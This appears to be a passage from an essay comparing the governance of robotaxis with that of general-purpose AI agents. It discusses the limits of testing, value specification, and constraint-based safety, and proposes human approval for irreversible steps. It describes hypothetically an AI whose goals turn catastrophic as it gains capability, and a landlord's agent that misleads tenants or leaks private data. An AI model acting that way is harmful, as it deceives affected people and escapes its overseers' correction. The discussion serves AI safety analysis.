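| People can test it in conditions close to those of real use | Holds in part | May turn dangerous as its abilities and incentives change |
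| People develop it step by step and can supervise each step | Mostly holds, but one update can reach every car | May improve so fast that it acts on whatever goals it has |

Testing has limits even with cars, as Waymo found when an update made its cars drive past school buses. Shulman and colleagues worry about a more serious version of this problem, in which goals that produced harmless behaviour lead to catastrophe once the machine becomes more capable.

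Their remedy is to build "choice machines", which pick actions by how good the expected outcomes are, and to give them values that fully reflect humanity's. A planner with a cost function is a small choice machine, and experience with planners suggests that specifying those values will be hard. Even the short published formula for the Munich planner contained a mistake, though a careful reader could spot it. A description of everything people value would be far longer, and a mistake in it could do much more damage.

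In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox also reject proposals to make general AI safe by constraining its behaviour, and want it to maximise what humans value. This is very different from treating AI as a product with a specification. In the Muehlhauser interview, Yampolskiy concedes that safety engineering can only work for machines that are not fully autonomous, and says that fully autonomous machines can never be safe.

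Constraints work fairly well on cars because a simple program can check whether a planned path comes too close to anyone. They may work less well on a much more capable machine, which could harm people in ways nobody thought to list, and a simpler program might not recognise a harmful plan.

The difficulties begin well before superintelligence. Compare a robotaxi with a general-purpose AI agent that answers a landlord's letters, keeps the accounts and arranges repairs. Four features make driving easier to govern:

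- *A narrow task.* A car chooses a path and a speed. The landlord's agent can delay a repair, mislead a tenant or share private data, and next month it may be doing a different job.
- *Old and detailed law.* Legislatures have revised traffic rules for more than a century, and the rules cover most of what a car does. Housing law is detailed too, but an agent that changes jobs needs a different body of law each time.
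- *Visible harm.* People usually notice a collision. A tenant who drops a valid claim after a misleading letter may never find out.
- *Frequent feedback.* Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week and record what happens around them. The landlord may learn of a mistake only if a tenant complains.

Driving has all four advantages to an unusual degree, though small shifts of risk between road users are very hard to detect and evidence about deaths takes years to collect. Success with cars is therefore weak evidence that the same methods will work for general-purpose agents. Failure with cars is more informative. If a company can't keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, which are marked and easy to define, we should be sceptical of anyone who promises that an agent will never mislead a tenant.

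The landlord's agent is easier to control than a car in one respect. Formosa and Ryan argue that cars must make some moral decisions themselves because there is no time to ask a person, but an eviction notice can wait an hour for someone to read it. But a landlord who had to approve hundreds of messages a day would soon approve them without reading them. It would make more sense to require approval only for steps that are hard to undo, such as evicting someone, and to check a random sample of the rest.
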